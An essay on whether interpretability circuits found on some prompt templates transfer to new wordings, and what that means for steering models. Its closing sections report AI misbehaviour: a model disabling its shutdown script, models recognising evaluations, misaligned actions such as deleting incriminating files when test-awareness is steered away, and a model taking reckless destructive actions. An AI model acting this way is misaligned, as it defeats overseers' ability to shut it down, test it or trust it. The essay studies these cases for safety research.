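| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 1.9 million | 0.320 | 0.411 |
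| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Dense model A | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Dense model B | 0.375 | 0.416 |

Among the sparse models, circuit overlap rises as the number of nonzero weights falls. On quote matching, two circuits of equal size would share 47% of their edges in the least sparse of these models and 51% in the sparsest, but 54% or 55% in the dense models, which have no limit on the number of nonzero weights. On else-elif, they would share 62% in the sparsest model, compared with 56% and 59% in the dense ones.

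The fairest comparison is between dense model A and the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, because their test losses, which measure how well they predict unseen text, are the closest. The sparse model's circuits overlap less than the dense model's on quote matching and about as much on else-elif. The sparsest model has a quarter as many nonzero weights and probably predicts text less well, so its better result on else-elif may come with a loss of ability.

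Gao and others also trained models with sparse activations, in which only a fixed share of the activations can be nonzero at once. With 3.7 million nonzero weights, allowing only half the activations to be nonzero reduced the overlap index from 0.312 to 0.257 on quote matching and from 0.392 to 0.329 on else-elif. CEAP may be less accurate for these models because it tracks only smooth changes, and their outputs can jump when an activation drops out of the permitted share. The models' circuits were still very faithful.

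Even where overlap increased, the model may not have merged anything. Wu and colleagues also saw overlap rise between the two tasks' circuits, so each component may just have been used for more tasks. Overlap can also rise because fewer edges carry any signal. Suppose each circuit consists of 500 edges picked at random from those that do. If there are 10,000 such edges, two circuits will share about 25, for an index of 0.03. If there are only 2,000, they will share about 125, for an index of 0.14. Wu and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how much of the increase comes from merging.

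The fixed circuit size makes the comparison harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues chose it because unfaithfulness was already very low, at 0.032 or less in every model. But if sparse training shrinks circuits, 5.2% of the edges may be far more than a sparse model needs, and the index weights surplus and essential edges equally. Comparing the smallest circuits that reach a given faithfulness might show either more sharing or less.

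The averages also leave out pairs of prompts from the same template. The plots show that sparse models still use different circuits for different templates, but without a same-template average it's hard to tell how much of the gap sparsity closed.

A more basic problem with limiting nonzero weights is that merging two templates' circuits is only one way for a model to use fewer weights. The model could instead reuse the same weights for unrelated tasks, which would make interventions more likely to cause side effects. Training a model specifically to use one circuit across templates would address the problem more directly, and Wu and colleagues raise this possibility as an open question.

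### Finding a circuit for each group of prompts

Researchers can also accept that a task has several circuits and look for one per group of prompts. Franco and colleagues do this for the families of IOI prompts they found by clustering. To represent each family, they pick the individual prompt's circuit with the smallest average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) to the others in the family. For example, if circuits A and B are 0.2 apart, A and C 0.3, and B and C 0.5, they pick A, which has an average distance of 0.25.

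A circuit averaged over many prompts can combine edges that the model never uses together. The representative circuit avoids this problem because it comes from a single prompt. But it is only the most central circuit in its cluster, and even a loose cluster has one. In Gemma-2 2B, whose circuits were hard to sort into families, a representative may be a poor guide to most of its cluster.

Franco and colleagues also compare the representative circuits of different families by the signals their attention heads receive. They combine the signals arriving at each head into one vector for the attending token and another for the token it attends to, then calculate the cosine similarity between heads in the two circuits. This identifies heads that respond to the same signal in both families, and cases where one head takes over another's role. A researcher planning an intervention could target a single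 head if it has the same role in both families, which is a promising option, but would have to change both heads where different ones fill that role.

Rai and colleagues propose a more general method, data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts before averaging any edge scores. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs, and treat all other edges as absent.
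3. Compress these lists of edges, which have about ten thousand entries for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama-3.1-8B, to twenty numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data in fewer dimensions.
4. Group the prompts with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and assigns each prompt to the nearest one.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

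In GPT-2 small, the method separated a mixture of prompts from two unrelated tasks, IOI and sequence copying, into four groups containing only IOI prompts and three containing only copying prompts. Circuits from the copying groups were highly faithful on copying and had almost no effect on nearly all IOI prompts, and the reverse held for circuits from the IOI groups. When Rai and colleagues split the same prompts at random, every circuit worked about equally well on both tasks because each group contained a mixture.

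Results were weaker within a single task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, all the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts ended up in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random splits also gave some separation in two of the seven pairs.

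For the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit had transferred, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split. This is only weak evidence against the method, since a circuit that already works on both variants leaves little to separate. In one Llama example, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three.

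In the within-task tests, the automatic rule for choosing the number of groups produced too many, so Rai and colleagues set it to the known number of variants. This gave the method information that someone with a new collection of prompts wouldn't have. Noise in the single-prompt edge scores could also separate prompts that the model handles in the same way into different groups.

### Assigning an unseen prompt to a group

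Even perfect groups are of little use for steering unless the researcher can tell which group a new prompt belongs to. Rai and colleagues leave this problem open. They check that their circuits collectively cover prompts left out of the search, but they use whichever circuit turns out best on each prompt, which nobody could know in advance.

The wording of a new prompt may sometimes be enough to identify its family. In GPT-2 small, the two families of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts correspond to the order of the names, so a simple program could sort new prompts. In Pythia-160M, the families follow the wording itself, so a prompt with new wording doesn't clearly belong to any of them. Rai and colleagues also warn that some groups of prompts may have no description that people can understand.

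A second option is to score the edges on the new prompt and find the nearest group. k-means will always return one, even for a prompt unlike anything in the sample. For example, if two groups have centres at 0 and 10, and all their members lie within 1 of the centre, a new prompt at 6 will join the second group although it resembles neither. It would be sensible to set a maximum distance and not intervene on prompts beyond it. This could prevent some of the failures on new templates, though it wouldn't extend the intervention to them.

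Scoring the edges also has practical problems. EAP-IG needs a corrupted version of the prompt, along with the right and wrong answers, and ordinary users supply none of these. ACC++, which Franco and colleagues use, needs no corrupted prompt, but without a known answer it would have to trace back from whatever answer the model was about to produce, which may be the one someone wants to change. Either method also adds a lot of computation to every response.

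Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. One circuit then covers each task by definition, so premise 1 no longer applies. But steering still depends on sorting new prompts correctly, and they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to tell which templates engage the same circuit.

### Guaranteeing that a circuit is stable

A circuit that changes when researchers swap a few prompts is a poor basis for any intervention. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against this instability. Its method, which works with any search algorithm, deletes each prompt with a fixed probability p, runs the search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. If an edge appears in more than a chosen share τ of the resulting circuits, the method includes it in the certified circuit. If an edge is absent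 from more than that share, the method certifies that it doesn't belong. The method treats all other edges as undecided and leaves them out.

The guarantee covers any set of up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula follows from how rarely any one prompt remains after deletion. With p = 0.95, a new prompt appears in only 5% of the samples. If nine prompts are added, a sample contains none of them with probability 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, so they can alter at most 37% of the samples. An edge that appeared in more than 90% of the circuits will still appear in more than half. A tenth prompt could bring that share just below half, so r is 9.

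Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged within this bound, but their proof shows only that a certified edge would still appear in most of the circuits. It doesn't guarantee that the edge would still appear in more than 90% of them, so if a researcher reran the whole procedure on the altered dataset, the edge could become undecided and drop out. Edges that were undecided the first time have no guarantee, so some of them could enter the circuit. The proof does rule out an edge switching from certainly in to certainly out, or the reverse. These guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the method uses random samples to estimate the share of circuits that contain each edge.

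#### Whether a new template falls within the bound

The bound limits the number of changed prompts, whatever their content, so a prompt from a completely new template counts as one change. For the IOI task, Anani and colleagues searched on 100 prompts with a bound of nine changes, so the guarantee still holds if nine of the 100 come from a new template. A dataset made up entirely of prompts from the new template would require 100 changes, far more than the bound allows.

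Changing the settings can't usefully raise the bound that far. For r to equal the number of prompts, the chance of deleting every prompt would have to be at least 1.5 − τ. Since τ is below 1, more than half of the samples would then be empty, and the certified circuit would depend mainly on what the search returns when it has no data. Anani and colleagues report bounds of 42 to 59 changes on their other language tasks when they delete 99% of the prompts. But with a dataset of 100, that leaves one prompt per sample on average and none in about 37% of the samples, so bounds this large mean little unless the dataset is bigger.

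More importantly, the guarantee covers which edges the search selects, not how well the circuit reproduces the model on a new template or what happens when someone changes the circuit. Anani and colleagues tested the first of these experimentally in GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG as the search algorithm, on IOI, a version of IOI with longer prompts, and the greater-than task. The reworded prompts add distracting material. In one IOI example, one person looks around the school while the other talks about a snack, and then the first person hands over the snack.

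For each test, they tried a range of circuit sizes and reported the size with the highest accuracy. Each cell for the circuits gives accuracy, then the share of the model's edges used:

| Task and prompts | Full model | EAP-IG circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, original | 1.00 | 1.00 with 30% | 1.00 with 12.9% |
| IOI, reworded | 0.98 | 0.99 with 80% | 1.00 with 48.7% |
| Longer IOI, original | 1.00 | 1.00 with 20% | 1.00 with 12.5% |
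| Longer IOI, reworded | 0.79 | 0.85 with 30% | 0.91 with 29.7% |
| Greater-than, original | 1.00 | 1.00 with 4% | 1.00 with 1.0% |
| Greater-than, reworded | 1.00 | 1.00 with 4% | 1.00 with 0.8% |

Certified circuits were at least as accurate as ordinary ones, with fewer edges. On the longer IOI prompts, however, the gain after rewording was six prompts out of 100, and the certified circuit beat the full model by twelve. As with S2 hacking, outperforming the model is not evidence that the circuit contains the right mechanism.

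In the IOI rows, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the edges to reach its best accuracy on the original prompts but 48.7% on the reworded ones. A circuit with nearly half the model's edges is too large to be a useful target for an intervention. Anani and colleagues also chose the circuit size and the certification settings by their results on the reworded prompts, which is impossible for an unseen template.

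Certified circuits showed their most striking gains in image classifiers. On photographs chosen because they fool such classifiers, the circuits scored 94%, compared with 7% for the full model. But the circuit for each class was tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

For steering, certification could favour the wrong edges. Suppose edge 1 matters only on template A, edge 2 matters only on template B, and edge 3 matters moderately on both. If each sample contains one prompt and the search keeps two edges, it will find edges 1 and 3 on template A and edges 2 and 3 on template B. With equal numbers of prompts from each template, only edge 3 will appear often enough to be certified. Ablating it should have some effect on both templates, but would leave the strongest edge on each untouched. Certification is therefore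 a reasonable way to find a shared core, as long as the researcher then measures how much of the behaviour that core controls.

#### Guarantees over small changes to the input

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds circuits whose output provably stays within a set distance of the full model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all the images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. It does this with software that can verify a property across the whole region. A related guarantee covers small variations in the values patched in outside the circuit.

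Hadad and colleagues tested this on small vision models. On a standard set of small colour photographs, 46.5% of circuits found in the usual way stayed close to the model across the whole region. All the circuits found with the new method did, and they were only slightly larger, but each search took about fifty minutes instead of a fraction of a second. The researchers acknowledge that verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

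This kind of guarantee is poorly suited to rephrasing, even in principle. A slightly brightened picture is still a valid picture, but no other wording is a tiny distance from "The keys to the cabinet". Rewording replaces whole tokens and often changes the prompt's length, so a region wide enough to include a new template would also include a vast number of inputs that correspond to no text.

### Using overlap as a measure of confidence

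Wu and colleagues suggest finding a circuit for each known template, measuring how much the circuits overlap, and trusting an intervention more when the overlap is high. This requires no new training or search method. Wu and colleagues don't test whether overlap predicts an intervention's success, though the idea seems reasonable, because a circuit shared by twenty templates may well be shared by a twenty-first. The closest experiments compare overlap with how well circuits work by themselves on new prompts, and even there overlap is mostly a poor guide.

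The best evidence for the suggestion comes from Rai and colleagues, who varied which of eight listed items a prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions had an index of 0.41. A circuit's faithfulness on another position's prompts also fell with the distance between the two positions. Overlap tracked transfer in this case, but a researcher could have made the same forecast from the distance alone, without finding any circuits. Across all the pairs they tested, those that transferred in both directions overlapped no more than those that transferred in only one.

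The Jaccard index couldn't have distinguished those two outcomes anyway, because it is the same in both directions. If a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely within one of 200, their index is 0.5 in either direction of transfer. A directional measure, such as the share of one circuit's edges that the other contains, would be more informative. Here that share is 100% for the smaller circuit and 50% for the larger. Since one-way transfer was the most common result, this difference may matter often.

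A single average also hides groups of templates, which looking at every pair would reveal. Suppose ten templates form two groups of five, with an index of 0.6 between circuits in the same group and 0 between circuits in different groups. An intervention might work well on one group and do nothing on the other, but the average over all 45 pairs is 0.27, which suggests that it will be unreliable on every template.

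The opposite error is more dangerous. If all ten known templates came from the first group, the average would be 0.6, and the researcher would have no warning about the second group. High overlap supports confidence only about templates that resemble the sample, so its value as evidence depends on how varied the sample is. Ten versions of a prompt written by one person will probably vary less than prompts written by thousands of users.

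Sparse training could also raise the overlap score between templates without making interventions safer, because overlap between tasks also rises. A researcher who compared circuits only across templates would become more confident about changing edges that the model was increasingly using for other tasks. Measuring overlap with circuits for unrelated tasks as well would reveal that risk.

The edge scores might give a better forecast than circuit overlap. CEAP's scores can be positive or negative, and across any set of edges that together carry everything from input to output, they add up to the full change in the model's output. Suppose the edges a researcher plans to swap account for +0.30 of a total change of 0.40 on one template, and −0.05 of 0.40 on another. She should expect a strong effect on the first and a slight reversal on the second, even if both templates' circuits include all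 of those edges. The forecast would be rough, because the scores come from the unaltered model and don't account for how later components respond to the swap. It also requires paired prompts from the template in question, so she could use it only for templates she has already thought of.

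## What follows for steering models through interpretability

Premise 3 of the argument against steering through circuits, that nobody can list every template for a task, is plainly true. A writer can keep adding phrases after "The keys to the cabinet" before the verb, or turn the same problem into a question or a fill-in-the-blank sentence. Wu and colleagues infer from this that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

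### Countless templates, possibly few circuits

Steering on unseen templates depends on how many different circuits a model uses across templates, and how often a new template uses a circuit that researchers haven't seen. A large number of templates doesn't by itself rule out steering, because a few circuits could handle them all, just as a rule with two cases sorts infinitely many whole numbers into odd and even.

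Wu and colleagues' inference seems more plausible for some models than for others. GPT-2 small's circuits fall into two main groups on both the agreement and IOI tasks, but new wordings of the IOI task may keep producing new circuits in Pythia-160M, and Gemma-2 2B's circuits hardly form groups.

A researcher could use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely the next template is to belong to a family she has not seen. The estimate is the share of templates in a random sample that are alone in their family. If 60 random templates fall into five families, and only one of those families contains a single template, the chance is about 1 in 60. If 20 of the 60 templates are each alone in their family, the chance is about 1 in 3.

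If Premise 3 were enough to rule out prediction, it would also rule out predictions that developers routinely make. For example, they use a sample of questions to estimate how often a model will name a country's capital correctly, even though nobody can list every way to ask for it.

### Testing on held-out templates

Reliable steering needs a low failure rate on the prompts people write, and a sample can provide evidence of that. Suppose a researcher draws 59 templates at random from those in use, uses none of them to find the circuit or tune the intervention, and finds that the model responds as intended on all 59. If the intervention failed on 5% of templates, the chance of 59 successes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. She can therefore reject a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, without knowing which circuit the model uses on any of the templates.

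Stricter standards require more templates. To reject a failure rate of 1%, she would need 299 templates without a failure, and for 0.1% she would need 2,995. If she wants to allow one failure and still reject a rate of 5%, she needs 93 templates instead of 59. She has to choose the number in advance, since adding templates until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. If she adjusts the intervention after seeing a failure, she needs a fresh sample of templates.

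Experiments on circuits have used few templates. If an agreement circuit worked on all fourteen templates that weren't used to find it, that would rule out only failure rates of about 20% or more on unseen templates, even if the fourteen were a random sample. Testing a thousand prompts per template wouldn't help much, because the prompts would all share the same few wordings.

A failure rate over templates can also differ greatly from the rate that users experience. If the intervention fails on 5% of templates, but people use those templates for half their prompts, it fails half the time. Sampling prompts from real use would avoid this, because common wordings would appear more often in the sample.

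The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to draw templates at random from real use. A developer with access to conversation logs could sample those, but she would first have to pick out the prompts that pose the task. Any automatic filter is likely to miss odd phrasings, and the intervention may fail on those. Outside researchers usually have no logs, and 59 templates invented by one author are not a random sample of real use because they reflect that author's habits.

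The prompts a model receives also change over time. A model that mostly receives short questions from people this year may receive long instructions written by other software next year, and the earlier test would provide little evidence of whether the intervention works on those instructions.

Some users will search for wordings that get around an intervention, and a failure rate low enough for ordinary use may not stop them. Suppose an intervention makes a model refuse a certain request but fails on 1% of phrasings. Someone who tries 100 unrelated phrasings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that avoids the refusal (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

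Even tests with perfectly sampled wording may not show how well an intervention works in real use if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. If those effects grew, success on test prompts would be weaker evidence of success on real ones.

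Still, testing on held-out templates would clearly improve on current practice. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers check whether claims about task circuits hold when the template changes. They note that some earlier studies tested paraphrases, but that this hasn't become standard.

### Explaining, shifting and guaranteeing

How much these limits matter depends on what someone wants to do with a circuit.

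A researcher who wants to explain why a model gave one particular answer needs a circuit only for that prompt, so it doesn't matter whether the circuit works on unseen templates. Franco and colleagues trace each prompt separately with this aim. They also used an automated system to describe the signals between attention heads in words, and report that a large fraction of the signals have reliable explanations people can understand. The obstacle is that single-prompt searches are noisy. A circuit averaged over many prompts is a poor substitute. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation can fit a model well on average and badly in a single case.

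Shifting average behaviour is more demanding but doesn't require success everywhere. For example, if a model gives sycophantic answers to 20% of prompts, an intervention might cut that rate to 4% on 70% of phrasings, do nothing on 25%, and double it to 40% on the remaining 5%. The overall rate would fall to 9.8%, a substantial improvement that a random sample of prompts would reveal, even though one phrasing in twenty gets worse. Whether the intervention is acceptable depends on how harmful its failures are. More flattery on a few phrasings is a nuisance, but doubling the rate of dangerous medical advice would be much more serious.

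Successful tests cannot guarantee behaviour on every phrasing, because an untested phrasing might still fail. A guarantee needs a proof that covers all possible inputs. Sharkey and colleagues regard such formal guarantees as out of reach for now, and the verification software that Hadad and colleagues used can handle only small models. Wu and colleagues' pessimism is fully justified when the aim is a guarantee.

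Like circuit-level interventions, written instructions, further training and output filters aren't guaranteed to work on every unseen prompt template. Someone choosing between these methods needs to know which fails least often and what the failures look like. The argument that there are countless templates doesn't help with this choice, because it applies equally to every method.

### Defining a task by its circuit

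Wu and colleagues agree with Franco and colleagues that circuits depend on the prompt, but the two groups respond to this very differently. Wu and colleagues informally describe a task as a collection of prompts that a person can handle with a single algorithm. One circuit should then be enough, and they take a model's use of several circuits as evidence of "a profound shortcoming of current models and notions of tasks".

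For Franco and colleagues, the variation is a reason to study individual prompts instead of tasks. Wu and colleagues describe this as a move from tasks to templates, but it goes further, because Franco and colleagues did not assume that prompts from one template share a circuit and grouped the circuits only after tracing them. They acknowledge that circuits would be a poor unit of analysis if every prompt produced an unrelated one, because nothing learned from one prompt would then apply to the next. Their case depends on circuits forming recurring families, so it is weakest for Gemma-2 2B.

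These positions conflict less than they seem to. A researcher explaining single answers can accept whatever circuit each prompt uses, while someone who wants to control a whole task with one change has reason to want the model to use a single circuit. I don't think using several circuits is otherwise a defect if users get the right verb on every frame.

Sharkey and colleagues had already identified reliance on human-defined tasks as a flaw in circuit discovery. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the prompts that engage one circuit, which would remove the flaw by definition but leave the same problem for anyone trying to steer a model. Someone who wants to change how GPT-2 small chooses verbs still wants the change to work on every frame. Under the new definition, agreement in that model would be at least two tasks, and she would have to work out which tasks make up what she used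 to call agreement and whether she has found them all.

The definition also needs a standard for "the same circuit". Searches on two prompts rarely return identical edges, so researchers would have to set a similarity threshold, and a threshold doesn't always sort prompts into separate groups. If prompts count as the same task when their circuits have a Jaccard index of at least 0.5, prompts A and B might score 0.6, B and C 0.6, and A and C only 0.3. B would then share a task with both A and C, even though A and C don't count as the same task. The grouping would also change with the search method, the circuit size, and whether researchers compare edges or whole heads.

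A worse mistake would be to decide which prompts belong to a task by checking whether the intervention works on them. The intervention would then succeed on the whole task, however badly it worked in general. The definition is useful only if a researcher can assign a prompt to a task before she intervenes. Wu and colleagues want a systematic account of how templates affect the procedures a model uses. With such an account, their definition would support claims that experiments could refute. For example, researchers could refute the claim that a change works on every prompt that engages a given circuit by finding such prompts on which backup heads compensate.

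### Whether control is the right goal

Leading researchers disagree about how much interpretability should aim at control. Sharkey and colleagues list better control of models among the field's goals, but doubt that interpretability is better at this than other methods. Developers can already change behaviour by rewriting instructions or training the model further, so an intervention on a circuit has to work better than those methods.

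In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It now picks problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for the real aim. According to Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, Nanda no longer sees a path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

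The best method can be simple. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment that would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the cause was confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They needed no circuit or steering direction, but a change to the prompt is no more certain than any other fix to work on new phrasings.

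Two of the team's other judgements bear directly on unseen templates. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would hold up better on new kinds of data, but found that they mostly didn't. Marks and colleagues' success in removing gender features from a classifier is a counterexample, but understanding a component evidently doesn't guarantee that the effects of changing it will generalise. The team also excludes tiny models such as GPT-2 small from the settings it considers robustly useful, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't carry over to larger models. Much of the evidence on both sides of the dispute about templates comes from GPT-2 small, so the same caution applies to it.

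The pragmatic turn has critics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen metric improves, and one commenter on the team's post complained that large parts of AI safety research no longer even try to solve misalignment. Others replied that partial measures can reduce risk substantially. The disagreement resembles the difference between shifting a model's average behaviour and guaranteeing how it behaves. The team also warns that a proxy task can mislead, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly say they should lie. It advises researchers to ask what happens on a different distribution of prompts, which held-out templates are meant to test.

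### Steering in Anthropic's safety tests

The DeepMind team's leading example of useful interpretability is a steering experiment that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model, Claude behaved very well in tests but often stated that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Researchers therefore tried to suppress its internal signs of recognising a test and checked whether it behaved worse.

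The researchers used fourteen directions. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers computed each of these four by subtracting the activations at the last token of one text from those at the last token of the other, then steered against it at every token of the test prompts.

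They measured how often the model took a misaligned action, such as deleting incriminating files:

| Test | Mentions being tested, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

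On the invented temptations, every direction made the model mention tests less often, but most led to misaligned actions on only 1 to 5% of prompts or on none. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features at the same strength as the other features. This had less effect on mentions of testing and never produced a misaligned action, so the increase in misaligned actions wasn't just an effect of disturbing the model.

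The most encouraging detail for new phrasings is that each direction made from text came from a single pair of short texts, yet affected long scenarios full of emails and tool instructions. Anthropic points out that one pair contrasts a simulated conversation with a real one, although the scenarios contain no conversation with a user. Steering against the direction from that pair still led the model to delete files it had otherwise refused to delete. The change in wording from these texts to the scenarios is much bigger than any in the agreement experiments.

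The size of the effect transferred far less well, and Anthropic calls it "highly dataset-dependent". On research sabotage, the increase amounted to one or a few prompts out of 50, which is hard to distinguish from chance. An earlier version of the same model was more sensitive to the steering, so researchers can't assume that a result will survive further training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* summarises the experiment with a misalignment rate of roughly 8%, but that was close to the largest effect any direction had on one set of prompts. The researchers had also tuned the steering strength by hand to make its effects as visible as possible.

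Anthropic also steered the model in 50 longer tests, in which another AI model played out a scenario over several turns. The steering had to be weaker to keep the responses coherent. Two directions, one a sparse autoencoder feature and the other made from a pair of sentences, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour at once. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites the work as a case where simple steering proved more effective than complex methods, though the two approaches look about equal in these tests.

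Anthropic checked its steering on varied prompts, but not on rewordings of the same scenario. The three tests differ not only in phrasing but also in subject, in the kind of wrongdoing they invite and in how obviously artificial they are, so they don't show how much phrasing alone matters. Testing several rewordings of each of the hundred temptations, with the steering settings fixed beforehand, would isolate the effect of phrasing.

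None of this required identifying a circuit. Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism behind the effect and suggests that circuit-finding methods might help explain it. The steering was also part of an audit, where occasional failure is easier to tolerate because the developer learns something if steering exposes bad behaviour in even a few scenarios. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because the model may be well behaved or the direction may not work on those prompts.

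Later results have the same ambiguity. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's findings from a similar experiment on that model in February 2026. Steering modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to assist misuse in deployment than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this in deployment. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be so difficult to find out which explanation is right.

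Anthropic also uses interpretability to read a model's internal state without changing it. This avoids the risk of a failed intervention, but the reading may still fail on new phrasings. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. Like a steering direction, a monitor built on such a signal would have to work in situations unlike those in which researchers first found it.
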